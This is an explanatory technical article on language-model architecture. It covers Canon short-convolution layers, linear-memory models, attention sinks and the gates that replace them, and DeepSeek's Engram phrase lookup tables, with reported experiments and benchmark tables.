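Each artificial task tests one skill. In the main one, the text lists pairs in shuffled order, each showing which item follows another, and the model must name the item $k$ steps along the chain without writing out the intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu trained models with 8 or 12 layers from scratch on this task. When training covered chains of up to eight steps, the ordinary transformer scored close to zero at four steps, while the one with Canon layers answered more than half the eight-step questions correctly. In another version, each name took five to seven tokens, so a single pair was much longer than the Canon window. The ordinary transformer failed completely at 16 steps, while the Canon version reached high accuracy.

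Canon layers also let transformers handle dependency networks about 30% larger and store 10 to 15% more facts when each fact appeared only 100 times in training.

Replacing a previous-token head cannot account for all of this gain. It saves at most one attention layer, and one extra layer should not let a model follow chains two to four times as long. Allen-Zhu also found that adding Canon in the first layer alone brought only a small fraction of the gain, and that models sometimes learned one-step questions no faster with Canon.

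In his explanation, a model masters one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To learn the next length, it has to adjust what its lower layers store at earlier tokens, and a Canon layer gives the training signal a direct route back to those tokens. The learning curves fit this account, though they don't prove it. He claims only that Canon speeds up learning, and expects that an ordinary transformer could learn the same task with enough training. Canon layers with fixed random weights also brought notable gains, which suggests that having some path between neighbours matters more than copying the exact pattern of a trained head.

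Part 4.1 then tested the design on ordinary text, with models of 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research on architecture. At this scale, a transformer with Canon layers was about as good as one without, and the advantage was mostly too small to distinguish from noise. Retraining the same model from a different random start moved its score by up to 4 points on one benchmark and up to 9 on another.

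A few large effects were still visible. A transformer without position codes did badly, but adding Canon layers brought it level with one that had rotary codes. Canon layers also brought GLA level with Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2 fell to the level of GLA when Allen-Zhu removed its short convolution, so much of the performance usually credited to the rest of its design came from that small component.

### Runs on a trillion tokens

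Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests whether the gains appear in larger models. Allen-Zhu published the code and results by December 2025 and the paper in November 2026. It covers 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Each of the largest took about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours, which cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the models are for comparing transformers with and without Canon layers, and the other 48 are for the same comparison in linear models.

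He trained every design at two or three learning rates, chosen from a wider search, so that the plain models were not left with bad settings. The table shows the result at the best of these learning rates for each test. The benchmark average covers 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. The last column gives the share of training tokens that the Canon model saves in reaching the plain model's final MMLU score.

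| Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Benchmark average, plain / Canon | MMLU, plain / Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 57.7 / 58.9 | 44.5 / 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 57.7 / 58.7 | 45.5 / 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 62.3 / 63.8 | 53.2 / 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 | 1 | 66.9 / 67.7 | 60.6 / 62.4 | 28% |

The gains are small but consistent, at 0.8 to 1.5 points on the benchmark average and 1.3 to 2.9 on MMLU. In every row, the worse of the two Canon runs beat the better of the two plain runs on that average. With 1.3 billion weights, the Canon model trained on one trillion tokens also beat the plain model trained on two trillion.

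Benchmark points are hard to compare across model sizes, so Allen-Zhu prefers to count the training tokens saved. He rounds the saving at 8 billion weights to 30%. Before counting slower training steps, a 28% saving is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. Slower steps reduce the gain only slightly with the merged code, but with the original code a 30% saving in tokens becomes about 20% in training time. The estimated token saving is reasonably stable for the largest model but much rougher for the smallest: moving the target score by a point either way gives 26 to 34% for the largest and 21 to 46% for the smallest.

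The saving does not appear to shrink between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, but he notes that three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. A slow decline would be easy to miss, because the estimates at the smallest size vary by more than the differences between sizes.

The failure to see a gain at 100 billion tokens was therefore misleading. Canon's gain was detectable in a larger experiment but not in a small one, whereas designers usually worry about the opposite, a design that looks good in small experiments and fades later. But Part 4.2 used better text as well as at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which of the two made the difference.

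The result should be discounted somewhat because the Canon recipe changes two things at once. It adds the convolutions, and it applies rotary position codes to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the plain transformers apply them to all. Part 4.1 found on artificial tasks that Canon helps with full rotary codes too, but none of the large runs separates the two changes. The different codes may explain much of the recipe's gain at finding a fact in 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, where the accuracy of 1.3-billion-weight models rose from 39.8% to 93.1%.

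Allen-Zhu was also testing his own design. His plain models seem to be a fair baseline, since the 8-billion-weight one scored 2.5 points higher than a similar Nvidia model trained on the same data with the same budget. He has released the code, results and trained transformers, so others can check the comparison. He reports that the 8-billion-weight Canon model matches Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a fifteenth of the training tokens, but most of that reduction has nothing to do with Canon, since his plain model also comes within about 0.6 points of Llama-3.1-8B.

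His largest runs are also much smaller than that of Marin, an open model discussed below. Multiplying weights by training tokens gives 8 billion-trillion for his runs and about 414 billion-trillion for Marin, some 50 times as much, even counting only the Marin weights active for each token. The largest gains from Part 4.1, on long chains of reasoning, are still unconfirmed in ordinary language models. Part 4.2 asked models for a person's birth year when the text gave only another person's birth year and said the two were born in the same year. Nearly every model did about as well as guessing, so the test could not distinguish between designs.

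### Linear models and short memories

GLA and Gated DeltaNet both store what they have read in a table of numbers, $S_t$, which the current token's query $q_t$ reads out as $S_t q_t$. They differ mainly in how they write to it:

$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$$\text{Gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

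GLA multiplies the old contents of its memory table by a factor $\alpha_t$ and adds the new key $k_t$ and value $v_t$. Gated DeltaNet looks up what the memory table already returns for the new key and writes only the correction, with strength $\beta_t$. This should reduce interference between stored entries, and Gated DeltaNet does score higher than GLA without extra Canon layers. Allen-Zhu improved both designs and matched them with Mamba2 in number of weights and memory size. The results table shows the benchmark average without and with Canon layers, after training on a trillion tokens. All the linear models keep their built-in short convolution in both cases.

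| Model | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 63.8 | 66.9 / 67.7 |
| GLA | 56.9 / 59.7 | 63.0 / 64.2 | 67.6 / 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 / 59.4 | 63.7 / 64.2 | 68.0 / 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 / 58.1 | 62.4 / 63.6 | 67.3 / 67.2 |

With Canon layers, GLA comes within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet at every size and beats Mamba2. The training losses of GLA and Gated DeltaNet almost coincide, with the same small bumps on the same batches of data. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the machinery in the more elaborate designs may just be a roundabout way of mixing neighbouring tokens. Some of it may do more than that, since Gated DeltaNet keeps a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion weights.

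The gain from Canon does shrink with scale for GLA, from 2.8 points to 1.2 and then 0.4, and the token saving falls from 62% to 40% and then 24%. GLA already had one short convolution, so these figures measure the benefit of adding more, not of adding the first to a transformer. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the transformer's saving will continue at every scale.

On these benchmarks, the simple linear models with Canon layers beat even the transformers with Canon layers, but the linear models have a serious weakness that the benchmarks barely test. Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences, each giving one person's birth year, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. Without the Wikipedia text, every model was at least 99% accurate. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%,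 while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-weight linear model scored 68%, while both transformers of that size scored more than 97%.

At 8 billion weights, each layer of a linear model stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and dates require. The difficulty seems to be that the question comes last, so the model must learn to retain every fact while reading irrelevant text. A transformer keeps a record of every token and can look back once it knows the question. Linear models also get better at this as they grow, but much more slowly than transformers. A common retrieval test does not detect this problem because it hides an artificial sentence about a "magic number", which stands out from the surrounding text.

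A short convolution can replace much elaborate design, but it reaches back only three tokens and cannot look things up as attention can. This may be why many recent models use attention in some layers and linear memory in others.

### Two large open models

Two open models far larger than Allen-Zhu's now use short convolutions. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Inkling, released in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) argues, as in the previous-token argument, that the convolutions handle local information and so leave the attention heads and experts free for other work.

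The other is Marin, from the non-profit project Open Athena. It has 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Its training on 18 trillion tokens ended on November 5, 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists convolutions over four tokens on the keys, on the output of attention and on the output of the feed-forward block. Inkling has them in the same places and also on the values.

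Neither model puts a convolution at position D, inside the feed-forward block. Part 4.1 predicted that a convolution there would cause trouble in mixture-of-experts models, because it needs neighbouring tokens side by side and they often go to different experts.

The adoption shows that engineers could make short convolutions work at this size and thought them worth including. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gain is, because both models differ from the standard transformer in many other ways, and Thinking Machines Lab published no ablation of the convolutions with Inkling. Marin also applies rotary position codes to only half the dimensions in its windowed attention layers and to none in its full-attention layers, and Inkling uses a learned substitute. This fits Part 4.1's finding that Canon layers take over much of the work of locating nearby tokens, but designers have other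 reasons to cut back on rotary codes, which often fail on texts longer than those in training.

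## Attention sinks and the gates that replace them

Adding a short convolution to a model does, with less computation, something that trained models already do. Trained models also contain structure that looks like waste. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a language model with 15 billion weights, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first token of the text, which usually has no bearing on the next word.

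An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. Sinks occur in nearly every kind of transformer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists opening tokens and delimiters in language models, special markers in older models such as BERT, and plain background patches in vision transformers.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

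An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its score $x_j$ for each token it can see into a weight:

$$A_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

A head's attention weights are all positive and sum to one. The layer adds the resulting weighted average of the tokens' values to the current token's representation, so the head has no direct way to contribute nothing.

Suppose a head can see four tokens and looks for something that most texts do not contain. The table gives the head's attention weights in four situations.

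| Situation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match, every score is 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No match, but token 1 always scores 6 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Token 3 matches and scores 10 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| No match, and token 1 is missing | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the first row, the head adds a meaningless mixture of all four tokens. In the second, nearly everything it adds comes from token 1, the sink, so if that token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. In the third, the sink barely interferes when a relevant token is present. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's value is near zero in several trained language models, and that setting it to exactly zero does very little harm.

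The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Softmax seems to be the root cause of sinks. In the experiments from *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024), models with up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when each attention weight depended only on its own score, so the weights no longer had to add up to a fixed total.

### Finding sinks in trained models

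Clark and colleagues noticed in 2019 that BERT's heads pay a lot of attention to full stops and to the marker that separates two passages. They suggested that this was a way for a head to do nothing. Researchers coined the term "attention sink" in 2023, when they tried to run chatbots on conversations longer than the texts the models were trained on.

A language model can save memory in a long conversation by keeping only the most recent tokens, but it may also need the first few. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity rose to 5,158, so its predictions were useless. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, so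 the content of the tokens hardly mattered.

The collapse happens because, without the sink, the softmax spreads its weight over tokens that the head was supposed to ignore (last row of the table above). Some models relied on sinks much more than others. Dropping the opening tokens raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to about 3,360, but that of Falcon-7B only from 12.12 to 17.90. Keeping the first four tokens let all the tested models run stably over as many as 4 million tokens without retraining, although they could still use only recent tokens.

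Timothée Darcet and colleagues found the counterpart of attention sinks in vision transformers that same summer. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account from Xiao's research group, these models repurpose uninformative background patches as scratch space. To address this, Darcet's group added registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't represent any part of the image. Registers absorb much of the attention that would otherwise go to the background, and they can improve the model's internal representation of the image.

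### Three ways to let a head do nothing

Registers build the workaround into the architecture. Xiao and colleagues tried the same for text by starting every training example with a learned token meant to serve as the sink. In models with 160 million weights, this made streaming simpler but did not improve predictions much. The model with this token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept only the token and the recent text. A plain model had to keep two early tokens to reach 18.05.

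A designer can also change the softmax so that no token has to serve as the sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025, add one learned number $s$ per head to the denominator:

$$A_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The weights now add up to less than one, and the remainder is not assigned to any token. If $s=6$ and the head can see three tokens that all score 0, they receive 0.7% of the attention between them. The programmer Evan Miller had earlier proposed fixing $s$ at 0, but when Xiao and colleagues tried this, their model still used early tokens as sinks.

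The gpt-oss design came from looking inside trained models. MIT HAN Lab reports that OpenAI's documentation credits the work of Xiao and colleagues. A sink token is more flexible than $s$ because it can match some queries better than others, while $s$ is the same for all of them.

The third design leaves the softmax alone and puts a gate after it. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's output $Y$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

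$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's input for each token, $W_\theta$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gate can have one multiplier for the whole head or one for each number in the head's output. Either way, the gate can switch the head off no matter which tokens it attends to.

Fu and colleagues show that these designs do nearly the same arithmetic. If the sink has weight $A_{\text{sink}}$ and a value of zero, the head's output is

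$$(1-A_{\text{sink}})\times(\text{the weighted average over the other tokens})$$

A sink therefore already acts as a gate, though indirectly. In gpt-oss, the factor that scales the head's output equals $\sigma(\log\sum_k e^{x_k}-s)$, so the head opens only when some token scores highly. The explicit gate depends only on the current token, so it can open or close regardless of the scores.

To maintain an attention sink on the first token, a head's queries must all resemble that token's key, and the other keys must differ from it. Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for telling the other tokens apart, especially in long texts. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots in which queries and keys look cramped in ordinary models and spread out in gpt-oss and gated models.

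### What the gate gained

Qiu and colleagues started from gates that other designers had included in larger changes, which made it unclear how much the gate itself contributed. In one such design, a gate chose among several versions of a head, and most of the gain remained when there was only one version. They then compared more than 30 variants and found that a gate on each head's output worked best. Only afterwards did they use attention sinks to help explain why. However, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had built a similar gate in 2023 specifically to help heads do nothing, because they wanted to remove extreme internal values that make a model hard to store at low precision.

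These extreme values, called massive activations, are a few numbers in a few tokens that grow far larger than the rest. They usually appear with sinks. Qiu and colleagues tracked both in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the gate's average value shows how far training closed it, and the largest activation is averaged over layers.

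| Change to attention | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate on each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before the softmax weights apply | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
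| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The best version of the gate let through only about 12% of the output on average, although training could have left it open. This is good evidence that heads need a way to switch off. A version that could not close below one half left the sink almost unchanged.

The perplexity results give less support to the idea that removing sinks improves the model. A gate on the values lowered perplexity by more than three-quarters as much as the best gate did, yet the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without any gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation for the gain. A head normally applies two matrix multiplications in a row, which are equivalent to a single one. Any non-linear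 step between them lets the head compute more. Much of the gain would therefore probably exist even if models did not form sinks.

The best gate lowered perplexity by 4.4%, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 2.5% in the loss. Using one gate per head lowered perplexity by 3.9% and required 1.6 million weights, while adding 400 million weights as extra experts lowered it by only 1%. Computing the gates adds less than 2% to the running time.

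Gates also make training more stable, possibly because massive activations cause rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. In training on a trillion tokens with a higher learning rate, a plain 48-layer model with 1.7 billion weights failed to train, while the gated model improved slightly.

It is unclear whether the gain holds with scale. In a 28-layer model with 1.7 billion weights, the reduction in perplexity shrank from 1.3% after 400 billion training tokens to 0.8% after 3.5 trillion. In the 48-layer model, the reduction grew from 1.8% after 400 billion tokens to 3.6% after a trillion. The longer runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates, and the experiments did not include a scaling-law fit.

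Qiu and colleagues trained a plain and a gated model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the models' position codes to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. They tested both models on RULER, a benchmark that measures how well models find and combine information in long prompts.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Before stretching, plain / gated | After stretching, plain / gated |
|---|---|---|
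| 4,000 | 88.9 / 90.6 | 82.9 / 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 / 79.8 | 37.9 / 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | 37.5 / 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | 31.7 / 58.8 |

The gated model is 27 points ahead at 128,000 tokens, but only 0.3 points ahead at the longest prompts both models had trained on. Sinks seem to do little harm at lengths seen in training, but they do seem to make a model fragile when its position codes change, perhaps because a sink depends on finely balanced scores. The gap might be much smaller for models trained directly on long texts.

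### Adoption

Alibaba's Qwen team developed this gate and put it into Qwen3-Next, then into Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as repeating a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer with a gate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, also has gates in its full-attention layers.

The Qwen team has since used gates in more places. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes replacing the unbounded gate of the original Gated DeltaNet with a sigmoid, which brought consistent improvements. A second gate controls what each layer reads from the output of earlier layers. At four times the best learning rate, the previous design's loss often spiked, while the new design trained smoothly. A separate comparison showed that the second gate was a major reason for this. The team now seems to value gates as much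 for stable training as for removing sinks.

### Different circuits for the same sink

Research in 2026 has made the picture more complicated. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how a sink forms in an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights:

1. The first feed-forward block turns the code for position one into a list that contains three extremely large numbers. These are the massive activations.
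2. Each head's key weights turn those numbers into a distinctive key for the first token.
3. Each head also adds the same learned list, a bias, to every query. The bias matches that key, so every later token gives the first one a high score.

They tested this account by intervening in the model. The first token normally received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text. That share fell to 25% when they removed the bias and to under 2% when they gave the first token the second token's position code. Erasing the first token's content changed nothing, which agrees with the line-break experiment.

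But none of these parts is essential to sinks. Sinks also form in many models without a query bias, and in transformers without feed-forward blocks or without position codes. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training will use whatever components are available, so removing one may cause the sink to form in another way. Yuval Ran-Milo also proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) that softmax attention needs a sink for certain tasks where a head must respond only to a trigger. Penalising attention to the first token could therefore damage the model. A gate avoids this problem because it gives the head another way to produce no output.

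Sinks can also broadcast information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in large vision transformers. One has a value near zero and lets a head do nothing. The other has a value of ordinary size, which the head copies to every patch of the image. The two look alike in attention maps, but setting the sink's value to zero distinguishes them, because this clearly affects the model if the head is broadcasting and barely affects it if the head is doing nothing.

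Fesser and colleagues examined a model in which registers took over most of the sinks' attention, but both do-nothing and broadcasting sinks reappeared in the registers. They then trained vision transformers with and without gates. Gating reduced the number of do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

They next gave the model a separate channel for sharing information across the image, with a training penalty that encouraged its use. With gates as well, broadcasting sinks fell to 0.53 per image and ImageNet accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 61.0% for gates alone. The channel and penalty without gates left the fewest sinks, 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, so having fewer sinks does not by itself make a model better.

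Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied why a gate on the output removes sinks instead of just reducing every head's output. A strong sink pushes many tokens' outputs in a common direction. In a gated Qwen model with about a billion weights, the gate weakened the patterns most closely tied to sinks more than other patterns. It also reduces the training signal that flows back to the first token, which probably keeps massive activations from building up.

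Gates let an attention head do nothing, but they don't ensure that it ever does anything useful. Fu and colleagues measured how often each head is open in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next. In all three, a few heads accounted for much of the activity while many others stayed nearly shut. They propose a training penalty that spreads activity more evenly across heads, and report that it improves models of up to 2 billion weights.

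### The million-token question

Several recent models accept prompts of a million tokens, about eight times the longest that Qiu and colleagues tested. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of sinks. The million-token figures in the Qwen3.8 report are about speed.

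Rizwan and colleagues have not measured sinks at a million tokens either. They published a plan for testing Kimi K3 and ran a pilot with models of about a million weights on texts of at most 768 tokens. In the pilot, the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across repeated runs of the same plain model, so the difference means little. After only 1,500 training steps, the gate was still mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the best model of Qiu and colleagues.

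In a control experiment, the researchers trained the plain model to predict only the final answer instead of every next token. The sink shrank from 31.6% to 4.9%, and the model answered about as many questions correctly. A head that must produce an output at every position, including many where it has no useful output, seems to need a sink. A gate can replace the sink, but only if training runs long enough for the model to use it.

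## Lookup tables for common phrases

Convolutions and gates change how a transformer moves information between tokens. Most of the weights are elsewhere, in the feed-forward blocks, which seem to store much of what a model knows. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward block works like a memory made of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token. Each unit compares $x$ with its key $k_i$, and the function $f$ turns the match into a strength. The block then adds up the values $v_i$, weighted by these strengths. Later work supports this picture. Researchers found individual units tied to particular facts, and methods such as ROME and MEMIT can change individual facts in a trained model by editing feed-forward weights, without retraining.

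A block of this kind takes more computation to look something up than an ordinary table does, because it computes the match with every key instead of going directly to the right row.

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed in 2024 how many layers a lookup can take. They gave a model the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activations for the last token, "Wales", after each early layer, and had a model generate a description from them.

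| After layer | What the description was about |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wales, as a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Wales, as a country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself |

The model takes about six layers to work out whom a fixed phrase refers to. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, cites this example as a reason to change the architecture. It argues that transformers waste layers by rebuilding the same table entries every time a familiar phrase appears.

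Researchers saw this structure in a trained model before the designers acted on it, but the table is an older idea. The word-representation method fastText used tables of short character sequences in 2017, and several later language models added phrase tables at their input. Interpretability gave the DeepSeek team a reason to put one deeper inside the network.

### How Engram works

The team's module is called Engram. At each token it does the following:

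1. It replaces the token with a normalised version, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the phrase formed by the latest two tokens, and the one formed by the latest three. Eight fixed scrambling rules, called hash functions, turn each phrase into eight row numbers.
3. It fetches those rows from tables of learned numbers and joins them into one long list, $e$.
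4. Two learned matrices turn $e$ into a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the key and the current token's numbers, $h$, sets a gate between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the value by the gate and adds the result to $h$.

Leaving out a short convolution that follows the gate, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $d$ is the length of $h$, and the bars mean that both lists are rescaled to a standard size.

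Hashing is necessary because there are too many phrases to give each its own row. A vocabulary of 99,000 normalised tokens allows about 9.8 billion pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples. In a table with 16 million rows, about 600 possible pairs share each row, although most of them never occur in real text. Two phrases that share a row in one table are very unlikely to share a row in all eight.

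The gate is meant to handle collisions that still occur and phrases with more than one meaning. It also makes Engram optional, since training can keep the gate nearly shut. The n-gram attention heads described earlier also match exact phrases, but they search the current text for an earlier occurrence. Engram retrieves information about the phrase learned during training, even if the phrase hasn't appeared earlier in the text.

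A bigger table takes up more memory but needs no more computation, because the module always reads the same number of rows. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can keep the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than memory on the AI chip, and fetch the rows before the network needs them. With a table of 100 billion weights stored this way, a model with 8 billion weights generated text only 2.8% more slowly.

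### Tests at equal size and computation

The natural alternative to a lookup table is a mixture-of-experts model, because it also holds far more weights than it uses for any one token. The experts that a token skips are spare capacity, which takes up memory but adds no computation. Cheng and colleagues asked how much of that spare capacity to move from experts into a table, holding total weights and computation per token fixed.

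The experiments used models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, about a tenth of them active for each token. Both models did best when the table got 20 to 25% of the spare weights. In the larger one, validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) fell 0.8%, from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109. Giving the table 60% was roughly as good as having no table, and giving it more made the model worse. The two settings differ only threefold in computation, so the similar best share is weak evidence for a general law.

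They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. To make room for the table in the 27-billion-weight model, they cut the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55. A third model also had 55 experts, but its table was more than three times as big.

| | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, bigger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billions) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
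| Weights in the table (billions) | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Active weights per token (billions) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about mostly obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

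At equal size, the table adds 3.0 points on MMLU and 5.0 on BBH. (The paper's abstract gives 3.4 for MMLU, but its results list that as the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.) It reduces loss by only 0.7%. The Engram model needed about 46,000 training steps to reach the loss that the plain model reached after 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.09 times. The gain in loss was about the same in the 10-billion and 27-billion settings.

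Oddly, a memory for phrases helped least on the tests of plain factual recall. PopQA scores hardly changed until the table was more than three times as big.

### Why reasoning improved

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the table freeing up layers. If the table supplies the meaning of a name at layer 2, the layers that used to assemble the name can do something else. They offer three kinds of evidence from inside the model.

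When the numbers inside the network after each layer were converted directly into a prediction of the next token, the Engram models' early layers came closer to the model's final prediction than the plain model's did. Layer 5 of the Engram model grouped inputs most like layer 12 or so of the plain model's 30. Plots of the gates showed that they opened as the text completed familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" or "By the way".

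This is good evidence that the table handles the early steps of recognising names, but weak evidence that this is why reasoning improved. The comparison of layers used only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help. A model can process names sooner without using the spare layers for reasoning. The direct test would be to train a deeper model without a table and see whether it makes the same gains. The gate plots are also selective, because the model has eight gates per token and the team showed the ones that best tracked phrases.

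The evidence from long texts is stronger because it controls for general model quality. The team took the Engram checkpoint whose loss matched that of the finished plain model, then gave both the same further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. The Engram model scored 97.0 on finding several hidden facts at once, against 84.2 for the plain model, and 87.2 against 77.0 on following a chain of variable assignments. These results fit the argument that attention heads have more capacity for distant text when something else handles local patterns.

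When the team also switched the table off in the trained model, scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. The team concluded that the table had become the main store of facts. But on TriviaQA, where the score fell to 29% of its former level, the model with its table on had scored only 1.9 points higher than the model trained without one. Most of the facts had evidently moved from the experts to the table, and the model had learned few additional ones. Switching a part off shows how much a network relies on it, which can be far more than the network gained from having it.

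### Tables in two large models

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team both put such tables into large models within the year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in two Engram modules, trained on 45 trillion tokens. The modules hold 26% of all the weights, close to the 20 to 25% of spare capacity that worked best in models about a hundredth of the size. They sit at the second and fifteenth layers, as in the 27-billion-weight model, and now look up phrases of four tokens as well as two and three.

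DeepSeek left out the short convolution because its gains did not justify the complexity it added when running the model. In the earlier ablations, removing it had raised the loss only slightly, while removing either the gate or the merging of equivalent tokens had raised it much more.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares its benchmark results with those of earlier DeepSeek models, which differ in size, data and type of attention, so the comparisons cannot isolate the tables' effect. The best available evidence comes from outside the company. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the tables to zero in the released DeepSeek model and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

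| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the main network (billions) | 552 | 125 |
| Weights in the tables (billions) | 196 | 51 |
| PopQA score with the tables | 52.4 | 39.6 |
| Points lost without them: PopQA | 36.8 | 12.9 |
| Points lost without them: TriviaQA | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Points lost without them: CMMLU (Chinese exam subjects) | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Without its tables, the DeepSeek model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong. The network could have learned to ignore the tables, but it came to depend on them heavily. As explained above, these numbers do not measure how much worse a model trained without tables would have been.

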